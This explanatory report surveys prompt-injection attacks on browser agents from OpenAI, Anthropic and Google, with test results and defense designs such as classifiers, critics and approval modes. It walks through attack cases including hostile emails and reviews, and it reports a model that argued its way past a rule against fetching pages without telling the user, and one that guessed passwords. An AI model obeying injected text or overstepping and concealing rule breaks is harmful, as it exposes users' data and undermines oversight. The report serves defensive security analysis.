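4. The attacker used the record to revise the injection, and repeated the process several times before settling on a final version.

The record was much more useful than a pass-or-fail result. If the agent noticed that an email came from an unknown sender, for example, the attacker could change the sender and try again. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over real attackers.

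Reinforcement learning suits the problem because a serious attack may take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked. According to OpenAI, earlier automated attacks mostly got a model to produce a certain phrase or take a single wrong action. The new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

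In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email and followed its instructions. It sent the user's boss a resignation letter and never wrote the reply.

The agent should have asked for confirmation before sending an email, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention a request. If the agent didn't ask, a single injection caused it both to follow hostile text and to skip the confirmation. That would be a serious failure, because OpenAI presented confirmations as a backup for when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But the demonstration may simply have left the confirmation out.

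OpenAI used the discovered attacks to train a new version of the agent's model, focusing on those the current version failed to resist. It released the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The attacks also revealed weaknesses in the monitors and in the model's safety instructions. When OpenAI saw real attackers use a new technique, it could add that technique to the same process of finding attacks and improving defenses.

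Revising failed attacks is a better way to find weaknesses than repeating a fixed set, because real attackers do the same. In the later BrowseSafe++ study, revised attacks succeeded far more often than the originals.

It is much harder to judge how much the update improved Atlas, because OpenAI did not publish the attacker's success rate before or after the retraining, or how many kinds of attack it found. Training a model to resist particular attacks probably makes those attacks less likely to succeed, but other attacks may still work. The most informative figure would be the success rate of a newly trained attacker against the updated product.

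OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Although the model had improved, OpenAI still gave users much the same advice as Stuckey had in October, which was to use logged-out mode where possible and give the agent specific instructions. It also told them to read confirmation requests carefully.

### The end of Atlas

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas and that the browser would stop working on August 9. It planned to replace Atlas with a new desktop app with a built-in browser, an updated Chrome extension, and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI later withdrew ChatGPT agent as well.

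The closure left users to secure some of their own data. Exporting saved passwords produced a file that anyone could read, so OpenAI told users to delete the file after importing the passwords elsewhere. It also warned that uninstalling Atlas might not delete cookies or browser memories.

OpenAI presented the closure as an upgrade. Its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the new features build on what OpenAI learned from Atlas and its users. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* promises better navigation, support for logging in to accounts, and downloads, which OpenAI had not allowed the agent in Atlas to make. The notice mentions security only as a reason for users to leave promptly, because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates.

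The press gave more commercial explanations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Shut Down Atlas Browser On August 9* (2026) reports that OpenAI had come to believe people want AI in the browsers and apps they already use. Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) connects the decision to OpenAI's cuts to side projects. This fits Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*, which reports that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that "side quests" had distracted the company and that spreading its work over too many products was slowing it down. Plans to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were public by then.

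## August 2025 onwards: Claude for Chrome and Claude's desktop computer use

In August 2025, two months before OpenAI launched Atlas, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome (later renamed Claude in Chrome), an extension that reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. It works with the accounts the user is already signed in to, so a successful attack can reach as much private data as one in Comet. Anthropic first relied on users to approve Claude's important actions, but within a year it was using a classifier for most of these approvals.

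### A preview for 1,000 users

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan to try the extension. It wanted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to start with sites they trusted. Anthropic's staff had already used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and handle expense reports. The company expected the pilot to reveal attacks and requests that its own tests had missed.

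The preview had several safeguards:

- **Site permissions:** Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to a website at any time.
- **Confirmations:** Claude asked before high-risk actions such as making a purchase, publishing something or sharing personal data.
- **Blocked site categories:** Claude could not use sites for financial services, adult content or pirated content.
- **Instructions and monitors:** The system prompt told Claude how to handle sensitive data, and Anthropic had begun to test classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

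The block on financial sites mattered more here than it would have in Operator's remote browser, because the user might already be signed in to a bank.

Users could also opt in to an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude took most actions without asking first, though some safeguards remained for highly sensitive ones.

### The August 2025 tests

Anthropic tested the extension on 123 prompt injection cases from 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards and 11.2% with them.

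All of these tests used autonomous mode, so they measured how well the model and its monitors resisted attacks when nobody was there to refuse an action. Most testers also had confirmation requests, and attacks may have succeeded less often for them, depending on how carefully they read those requests.

In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer told the reader to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no additional confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking, when it should have ignored the instruction and also should have asked before deleting anything. With the new safeguards, Claude recognized the message as phishing.

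Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. The new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not publish the number of test cases, and the result is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop other types of attack.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. His standard is very strict, but 11.2% is too high for an agent that reads a person's email. Anthropic seems to have shared some of this concern, since it wanted the rate much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely.

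### A stronger attacker in November

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025. Alongside the release, it published results from a new test in which an automated attacker tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
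| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards around the model. Replacing the August safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 7.6% to 1.4%, while moving from Sonnet 4.5 to the more resistant Opus 4.5 lowered the rate from 1.9% to 1.4%.

Anthropic had improved the classifiers that scan web content for attacks and how they steer the model after detecting one. It had also trained the model with reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing to follow them.

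These percentages are averages over all attempts, so they understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%.

The true figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in a few vulnerable situations. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a different test, by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 99%, so clustering lowered it, but most attacks still succeeded by that point.

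Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of around 1% was still a meaningful risk. But it extended the beta to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on December 18, according to *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, its updated launch post.

### Professional attackers and a new test set

Anthropic changed its tests again in 2026. By the time it made the extension generally available, it had found that no attack in its earlier evaluation succeeded against its three newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Because that evaluation could no longer show which model was safer, Anthropic replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

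Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the new test, which has 129 environments that the models never saw in training. Anthropic chose them so that the model always encounters the attack. The attacker has ten attempts in each environment, and software checks whether the attack worked. The models ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which can use the Chrome extension. The table shows results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

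| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Opus 5's perfect score reflects the model and the product's safeguards together. Without the safeguards, attackers breached 11 environments, and about 43% of their attempts in those environments succeeded. An attacker targeting one of them would probably have needed only a few attempts.

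Trained resistance also varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, though Mythos 5 is one of Anthropic's most capable models. Extended thinking did not reliably improve resistance either. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser, but lowered it from 17.4% to 7.0% in a separate test on coding tasks.

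Zero successful attacks in 129 environments is a very good result, but attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar environments. The success rate also depends on which model the customer chooses. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic reports that 0.3% of attacks got past the full safeguards when the extension ran Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed these attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

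Anthropic publishes more on this subject than its competitors. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found injection tests on four kinds of task for Opus 4.8, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. Publishing detailed results makes a company easier to criticize, so Anthropic's high rates without safeguards don't show that its agents are worse.

One direct comparison points the other way. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The benchmark covers coding and other tool use as well as graphical interfaces, so the results are only indirect evidence about browser extensions.

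### Why the figures do not form one series

Anthropic changed the attacks, the number of attempts and the way it counted them, so the figures of 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% don't establish steady progress.

| Published | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 fixed cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
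| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | 3.7% (Opus 5) | 0% (Opus 5) |

At least one more version came in between. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards succeeded in one of 148 environments (0.68%). Attacks on Mythos 5 later succeeded in 71 of 129. The attacks had become much stronger, and the later model was probably not so much worse.

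Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 give a better idea of how much the test matters, because Anthropic ran the same model on the new attacks. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the attack success rate was 16.7%, about 12 times the 1.4% Anthropic published for the model at the time. Changes to the model's thinking setting and to the grading may explain some of the difference, but the stronger attacks are the most likely reason for most of it.

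The safeguards were less effective against later attacks. In August 2025 they stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but they stopped only one in 20 such attacks on Opus 4.5 by November's attacker. The November safeguards stopped about four in five in their original test, but only about one in 20 of the red-teamers' attacks, lowering the attack success rate from 17.6% to 16.7%.

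The latest zero warrants caution because safeguards have twice looked effective against existing attacks and then done very little against the next ones. The current safeguards may last longer because they include a check on Claude's actions, which can stop a harmful action even if the attack that caused it is new. This will remain uncertain until someone tests them against attacks developed after their release.

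Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it was given. This caution could help honest users more often than injection resistance does, because the model can make such mistakes without an attacker.

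### Three ways to approve an action

Anthropic renamed the approval modes as it widened access. By August 2026, Anthropic's permissions guide listed three:

| Mode | Before Claude acts | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user reviews Claude's requests | Ask before acting |
| Automatically approve | Claude screens the action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user | None |
| Skip all approvals | Nothing screens the action | Act without asking |

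With manual approval, Claude can first present a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it without asking about each step. It asks again if it needs another site or is about to do something sensitive, such as downloading a file. How well this protects the user depends on the plan. A user who approves "read my email and reply to meeting requests" has let Claude read every message in the inbox, including any from an attacker.

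Automatic approval works in several steps:

1. Probes, which are monitors for incoming content, scan each page or email for a likely injection. If they find one, they warn Claude to treat the text with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary.
2. Claude proposes an action, such as opening a new site or typing into a form.
3. A classifier compares the action with the user's original request.
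4. If the action looks safe and matches the request, it goes ahead. Otherwise the classifier blocks it.
5. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it returns to asking for permission at each step.

The fallback in step 5 is sensible because an agent that is blocked repeatedly is either under attack or doing something the classifier can't judge. The extra checks use up more of the customer's usage allowance. Skipping approvals entirely avoids interruptions without that extra usage, but it is the most dangerous way to avoid them.

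Automatic approval was the default in the extension's Cowork side panel by July 2026, according to Anthropic's safety page at the time. It was still the default in November, when the side panel ran as a Cowork session on the Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic was extending the Cowork version to Pro, while Enterprise customers kept the older version until their administrator turned on Cowork in the cloud. Users can switch back to manual approval.

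The default matters because most people never change it. In the 2025 preview, users had to opt in before Claude worked without asking, but a year later many had to opt out if they wanted it to ask. Anthropic had added strong monitors, so the newer default may well be safer than the old autonomous mode, but users now had a much smaller role in supervising Claude. The extension had also gained scheduled tasks, which can run when nobody is available to approve anything.

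### Banks allowed, purchases forbidden

According to the permissions guide, Claude needs the user's explicit approval in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. On some sites, it must also ask before every action, regardless of mode.

Even with the user's approval, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts, execute trades, handle card or ID data, or permanently delete emails and files. The ban on permanent deletion would have forbidden the deletions in Anthropic's 2025 example.

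In August 2025, Claude could make purchases after a confirmation. A year later, Anthropic prohibited them altogether.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened its rule on financial websites. It blocked them in the preview, but its safety page from November 2026 lists only adult and pirated content as blocked, and Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site. This lets users have Claude look up a payment in a bank statement, but it also replaces a product guardrail with a decision by the user, who may say yes once and then forget that Claude can access the account.

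The two changes shift protection from blocking sites to blocking actions, so Claude may open a banking site but may not transfer money. This is more useful than blocking the site completely, and it probably prevents the worst financial losses. It protects privacy less, since an attacker doesn't need a transfer to learn the account balance.

It is unclear how firmly the product enforces these prohibitions. When a user skips all approvals, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically, so some of the rules may depend on training alone in that mode. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them, including purchases and financial transactions, which suggests it is not certain that Claude will never make them.

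Passwords are better protected. Customers who use the password manager 1Password can let it fill in logins directly, so the password and any one-time code never reach Claude. This serves the same purpose as takeover mode, but the user doesn't have to be present. As with takeover mode, the agent can access the account after the login.

An organization's administrators can turn the extension off or restrict it to a list of approved sites. In organizations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US law on health data, the extension is off by default and can't open any site until an owner allows some. Elsewhere, Claude can usually open any site that nobody has blocked. A list of approved sites is safer for workplaces whose staff need Claude on only a few internal sites.

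### The case for automatic approval

The main argument for automatic approval is that people who have to approve many harmless actions will soon approve nearly everything. If a task takes 50 actions and each one needs approval, a user who runs five tasks a day will click "allow" more than 1,000 times in a working week, and may go months without seeing a request they should refuse. Reading each request carefully would be a poor use of time, and the habit of approving is hard to break when a request should be refused.

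Anthropic's test results show how attentive the user would have to be. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time. With automatic approval, one attempt in about 1,300 did. If a person reviewed the actions instead, and nothing else stood in the way, the success rate would be

31.5% × (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of hostile actions that the person notices. A user who noticed 80% would let through 6.3%, and one who noticed 95% would let through 1.6%. To match the automatic system, the user would have to catch all but about one in 400.

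This comparison is somewhat unfair to manual approval, because Cowork runs its probes in every mode and would stop some of the attacks before the user saw them. The user would also have fewer attacks to catch with models such as Opus 5 that rarely follow injections. Still, hardly anyone could match the classifier on these attacks by reading a stream of requests in a side panel.

People are better than the classifier at catching other problems. If a user asks Claude to email a contract to Anna and the address book contains two Annas, sending it to either one matches the request. The classifier may therefore not flag a mistake, while the user would notice the wrong surname at once. Confirmations are most valuable for a small number of consequential actions where only the user knows what they wanted. Anthropic similarly recommends close supervision or manual approval for work that involves money,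 important files or messages in the user's name.

The injection scores also do not measure false alarms. In its announcement of the general release, Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. Users frustrated by needless blocks can respond by choosing to skip approvals in the menu.

### Can Claude check its own work?

A model that checks its own actions may repeat its errors when it does so. If Claude believes that a fake message from the security team is real, it may also believe that the user wants the emails deleted.

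Anthropic says that probes inspect what comes in and the classifier inspects what goes out, so an attack has to defeat both. Its system card also describes the two layers as failing independently. Acting at different points makes independent failure more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic uses the same growing library of attacks to train its models and improve its safeguards, so none of them may be prepared for an attack unlike any in the library.

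The attacker's text may also reach the classifier. According to the safety page, the classifier has access to the latest screenshot. It needs the screenshot to determine what a click will do, but the screenshot may contain the same fake message that misled Claude. A classifier given only the user's request and the proposed action would be harder to manipulate, but less able to determine what the action would do.

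The BrowseSafe++ results imply that a second copy of a model would miss about a quarter of the attacks that had fooled the first. If that applied to Opus 4.8, self-checking would reduce its attack success rate from 31.5% to about 8%. Anthropic's safeguards reduced it to 0.08%, far below this estimate for self-checking, at least on these attacks.

A more worrying kind of shared error involves no attacker. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model had once been clearly told not to fetch web pages through the command line. The model considered the rule, produced an argument that it did not apply, fetched a page and did not tell the user. An early version also guessed common passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the interactions that Anthropic monitored, and in those attempts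 the model was trying to finish the user's task.

A checker that compares actions with the user's request has difficulty catching such behavior, because the action does serve the request. A checker that reasons like the agent may also accept the agent's justification. Fixed rules in software are a better defense here, because if the extension can't open a site, Claude's reasons for opening it don't matter.

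A vague request also gives the classifier little information, so Anthropic's advice to write specific prompts helps the classifier as well as Claude.

### Beyond the browser

The extension can operate websites but not other programs. Anthropic directs customers to the Claude desktop app for working with files on their computer and other applications. Someone who needs help only with a web form therefore doesn't have to give Claude access to the rest of the machine.

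Desktop use involves the kind of task Anthropic opened to developers in its 2024 beta, but now ordinary customers use it with their own files. Many of the browser's guardrails don't work on the desktop. A list of approved websites doesn't restrict Claude in a spreadsheet program, so limits on desktop use have to apply to applications and files.

Claude models have become much more resistant to prompt injection on graphical interfaces. Anthropic tests this with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to the test cases and gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reported a 78.6% attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, which would correspond to 11 of the 14 scenarios. Shade breached seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5, both running with extended thinking and without safeguards.

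The overall success rate against Opus 5 was 0.54%, or about 15 of 2,800 attempts, but all 15 successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The probes reduced the number of successful attempts to about seven.

Probes were also much less effective in this test than the full safeguards were in the browser. They stopped about 28% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, while automatic approval stopped more than 99% in the browser test. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it suggests that the action classifier provides most of the protection. Anthropic's published results for desktop-style tasks include only the probes, so they are little help in judging how safe a desktop agent would be with a classifier checking its actions.

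Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Someone who picks a cheaper model to run many desktop tasks may therefore get less protection on those tasks.

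Trained refusals have been less reliable on graphical interfaces too. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly connected to crime but refused the same tasks when given them as text, according to The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills*. Opus 4.6 did the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in such settings.

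Refusal rates did not rise steadily in later models. On 112 harmful computer tasks, such as compiling information about private individuals, Opus 4.8 refused 82% and Opus 5 refused 94%. Haiku 5.5 refused about 83% in October 2026, up from 59% for its predecessor and higher than Opus 5.5's rate. If Anthropic used the same tasks throughout, its leading model's refusal rate fell by more than ten percentage points between July and September, while its resistance to injection held steady or improved.

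Like confirmations, automatic approval can't make up for weaker refusals, because the classifier compares each action with the user's request, and actions that carry out a harmful request will match it.

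## December 2025 onwards: Google moves its agent into Chrome

In December 2025, Google published the security design for an agent inside Chrome, and in January 2026 it released the agent as auto browse. Like Claude in Chrome and Comet, auto browse works with the accounts the user is already signed in to. Google uses a model that doesn't read the page to check the agent's actions, whereas Anthropic's classifier checks Claude's actions using a screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text.

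### A safety decision for every action

Google had already included a separate safety check in Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for developers that it launched in October 2025. The model operates browsers and mobile apps, and The Decoder reported at the launch that Google was using it in Project Mariner, its earlier browser agent. As with Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, the model requests an action and the developer's program carries it out. Google's safety service reviews each request before the program acts on it.

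Google's developer documentation from October 2026 describes the procedure for its current models:

1. The developer's program sends the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click at a certain point, and explains what the action is for.
3. The safety service classifies the action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. In an earlier version of the documentation, Google also treats a missing decision as permission.
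4. If the action requires confirmation, the program shows the user the service's explanation and waits for an answer.
5. If the user agrees, the program performs the action and includes an acknowledgment when it reports the result. If the user refuses, the program can send the model different feedback or end the session, according to Google's *Computer Use model and tool*.

This saves developers some of the work of deciding which actions need approval, which Anthropic left to them in 2024. But the developer's program receives the decision along with the action, as it does with OpenAI's warnings, so a program that ignores the decision will carry out the action without approval.

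Google's sample code makes this mistake easy. The main example performs every action without checking for a safety decision. A separate snippet adds the check, but its function for asking the user only prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". If developers forget to replace this with a real question, their program will approve everything and send Google an acknowledgment each time.

Google later added seven safety policies that help determine when the user has to confirm an action, including policies on payments, messages, new accounts and legal terms. Developers can switch some of them off. In Google's example, a developer disables the policy on modifying data so that the agent can archive old logs. Disabling it is reasonable for a folder of logs, but would be a bad choice for an agent with access to anything important, because the same policy covers sharing and deleting files.

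According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, Google clarified in June 2026 that switching off a policy does not guarantee that the requests for confirmation stop, so programs still have to handle them. In the same update, Google removed Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from its safety instructions, and the October documentation no longer lists it among the supported models.

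Google also offers a monitor that scans screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. It is off by default, while Anthropic's equivalent is on unless the customer asks to opt out. Only some of Google's examples turn the monitor on, and the shortest doesn't. Anthropic's default is safer because developers who never look at this setting have probably built few defenses of their own.

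### A critic that doesn't read the page

In Chrome, Google controls both the model and the browser, so it doesn't depend on a developer's program to carry out its safety decisions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google used that control.

The main Gemini model acts as a planner, reading the page and proposing each action. Google trained it on known attacks and tells it to prioritize the user's instructions over the page's. Parker still considers it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read text that strangers wrote.

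Google therefore added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. After the planner proposes an action, the Critic receives metadata about that action and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The Critic never receives unfiltered web content, so a fake message from an employer's security team, like the one that led Claude to delete emails in Anthropic's tests, would not reach it directly. If the user had asked the agent to buy a T-shirt, the Critic would only have to judge whether deleting emails serves that goal.

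The idea comes partly from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the plan. Chrome withholds such text only from the model that checks the plan. This isolation is weaker, but an agent can hardly plan its clicks on an unfamiliar website without reading the page.

An attacker may still be able to influence the Critic through the planner. Google has not published what the metadata contains. If it includes the text the planner is about to type, or the planner's description of an action, a hijacked planner could pass the attacker's words to the Critic. Parker claims only that a web page can't poison the Critic "directly".

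The Critic also has less context than a model that can see the page. A click on a button labeled "Continue" may look harmless even if that button places an order. Parker acknowledges this but argues that the Critic has a simpler task, since it only has to approve or reject.

After a veto, the Critic gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries another approach. It can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. This keeps false alarms cheap. Suppose the Critic wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one needless veto in a task of 50 actions would be

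1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Most of these vetoes would cost the user only a short delay, whereas a false alarm from Operator's monitor paused the task.

The feedback could also help an attacker who has already hijacked the planner, because it gives the planner a hint about how to make the next attempt look acceptable. If the Critic missed 5% of hostile actions and the planner got five independent attempts, at least one would succeed

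1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

of the time. Both percentages are invented, and Google has published neither the Critic's error rates nor the number of attempts it allows. Perplexity's researchers were more cautious in BrowseSafe, where the agent receives a placeholder that leaves out the details of the attack.

### Limits on which sites the agent can use

The same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from carrying data between websites. Google's answer is Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one website, and for each session Chrome is supposed to keep two lists of them:

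- **Read-only origins**, whose content the agent may read.
- **Read-writable origins**, where it may also click and type.

Suppose the agent compares T-shirts on a review site and buys one from a shop. It needs to read the review site but not type there. If only the shop is on the read-writable list, a hijacked agent can't post the user's home address on the review site, because Chrome won't let it type there.

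A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. Like the Critic, it doesn't receive untrusted web content. Before Chrome loads a new site, a variant of the Critic checks the site's relevance, whether the planner or a page initiated the navigation. Chrome also withholds embedded content from unrelated origins, so an advertisement that the user can see on a shop's page may not reach the planner.

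Chrome separately checks web addresses, which can carry stolen data to an attacker's server. The model can open an address it wrote itself only if that address is known and public, so a newly invented address containing a private code should be blocked.

Google's first version tracked only the read-writable origins, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. Parker does not explain how this version limited reading. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again describes the restriction to relevant sites but does not mention the two lists, so it is unclear whether Google has since added the missing one.

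### One hostile review

Chrome also has a classifier that checks every page the agent visits for prompt injection. It runs while the planner is working, and if it flags a page as deliberately targeting the agent, Chrome blocks actions based on that content.

To see how the parts work together, suppose a user asks for a plain T-shirt under $30. A customer review on the shop's page claims that buyers must verify their identity, and tells the agent to copy the latest security code from the user's Gmail and enter it on another website.

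1. The planner receives the review. Chrome's filter for embedded content doesn't help, because the review is part of the shop's own page.
2. The classifier may recognize the attack. Reviews in ordinary visible text are difficult, though, and Perplexity's first BrowseSafe detector missed about a quarter of the attacks written into visible paragraphs.
3. If the classifier misses the review, the planner may still ignore it because of its training.
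4. If the planner follows the review, it proposes to open Gmail. The gating function should find that email has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, and Chrome then doesn't open the inbox.
5. The attack gets further if the user has asked the agent to apply a discount code from an email. Gmail is then relevant, and the planner can read the security code there.
6. The planner proposes to open the attacker's website. The relevance check should reject it, and the address check should stop the planner from hiding the code in a made-up address.
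7. The planner could instead publish the code in a review on the shop's site, where it is allowed to type. The Critic should veto this, since writing a review doesn't help to buy a T-shirt. If it doesn't, the agent is still supposed to ask the user before submitting a form.

The design therefore protects well against one site stealing data from another. In Brave's attack on Comet, a Reddit comment led the assistant to Gmail when it had been asked for a summary. Chrome's gating function would have had a good chance of stopping that at step 4.

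A less ambitious attack would be harder to stop. The review might falsely claim that the cheapest shirt falls apart in the wash and recommend another one from the same shop for $29. The agent stays on the site, the price fits the budget, and adding a shirt to the cart is what the user asked for. Only the classifier or the planner's training could prevent this. At checkout, the user would see a T-shirt under $30 and have little reason to object.

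The loss here is a few dollars, but the same trick would matter more if the user had asked the agent to choose a hotel or an electrician. In the BrowseSafe++ study, attackers found it easier to alter an agent's answer than to make it change something, so Chrome's strongest protections don't cover the attacks most likely to work.

### Steps that need the user

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the steps that involve the user, as of August 2026:

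| Step | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Starting a task | Reviews the plan and starts it |
| Opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | Confirms |
| Signing in with a saved password | Gives permission |
| Sending a message, submitting a form, changing data or scheduling an event | Confirms |
| Finalizing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account | Takes over |

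These safeguards vary in reliability. For banking and medical sites, Chrome compares the address with a list, so the question appears regardless of how the planner interprets the page. Sites that aren't on the list don't get this protection.

Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before making purchases or sending messages. Google uses both fixed checks and models to decide when to pause, but doesn't explain which steps depend on which. Berschadski claims that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page contradicts this by listing a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes that auto browse might make. The help page is probably more accurate, since it agrees with Parker's description. Google also makes users responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

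Passwords are better protected because the planner doesn't receive them. If the user allows it, Google Password Manager signs in to the site, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal the password. OpenAI had blocked its Atlas agent from using saved passwords at all, which was safer but meant users had to log in themselves.

Permission for Gemini to sign in to a site also lasts beyond the first login. Chrome keeps a list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and the user can remove sites from it in the password settings. A person who approves a login to renew one subscription may not remember months later that the agent can still sign in to that account.

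The rules for purchases have changed little, but those for posts and messages may have become looser. When the agent launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the button themselves to buy something or post on social media. Google said the agent would either ask for confirmation before these steps or have the user finish them. By August, Google listed sending communications among the steps that need only a confirmation, while users still had to make payments themselves.

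### From desktops in the US to phones in India

Google released auto browse on January 28, 2026, for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Google's *The new era of browsing* mentions testers who used it to collect tax documents, check whether they had paid their bills, and file expense reports. These tasks give the agent access to sensitive records.

The agent works in its own tab while the user visits other sites. Jacobs, in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, reports that users don't need to monitor it because Chrome alerts them when it needs permission or has finished. On its help page, however, Google calls monitoring the most important protection against the risks. Pro subscribers could start 20 tasks a day and Ultra subscribers 200. Hardly anyone will watch 200 tasks a day, so most users will rely on the alerts.

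Chrome keeps good records for checking afterward what the agent did. A work log shows each step as it happens, and the browsing history marks the pages the agent visited. Atlas left its agent's visits out of the history.

In April, Google extended auto browse to business customers in the United States. *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) explains that administrators can turn it on through a policy for eligible users of Google Workspace, Google's office software. By August, Google was also promoting data loss controls that apply to agents as well as employees. If an employee isn't allowed to export a file, the agent isn't either. This limit is dependable because it doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack, but it doesn't protect files the employee is allowed to export.

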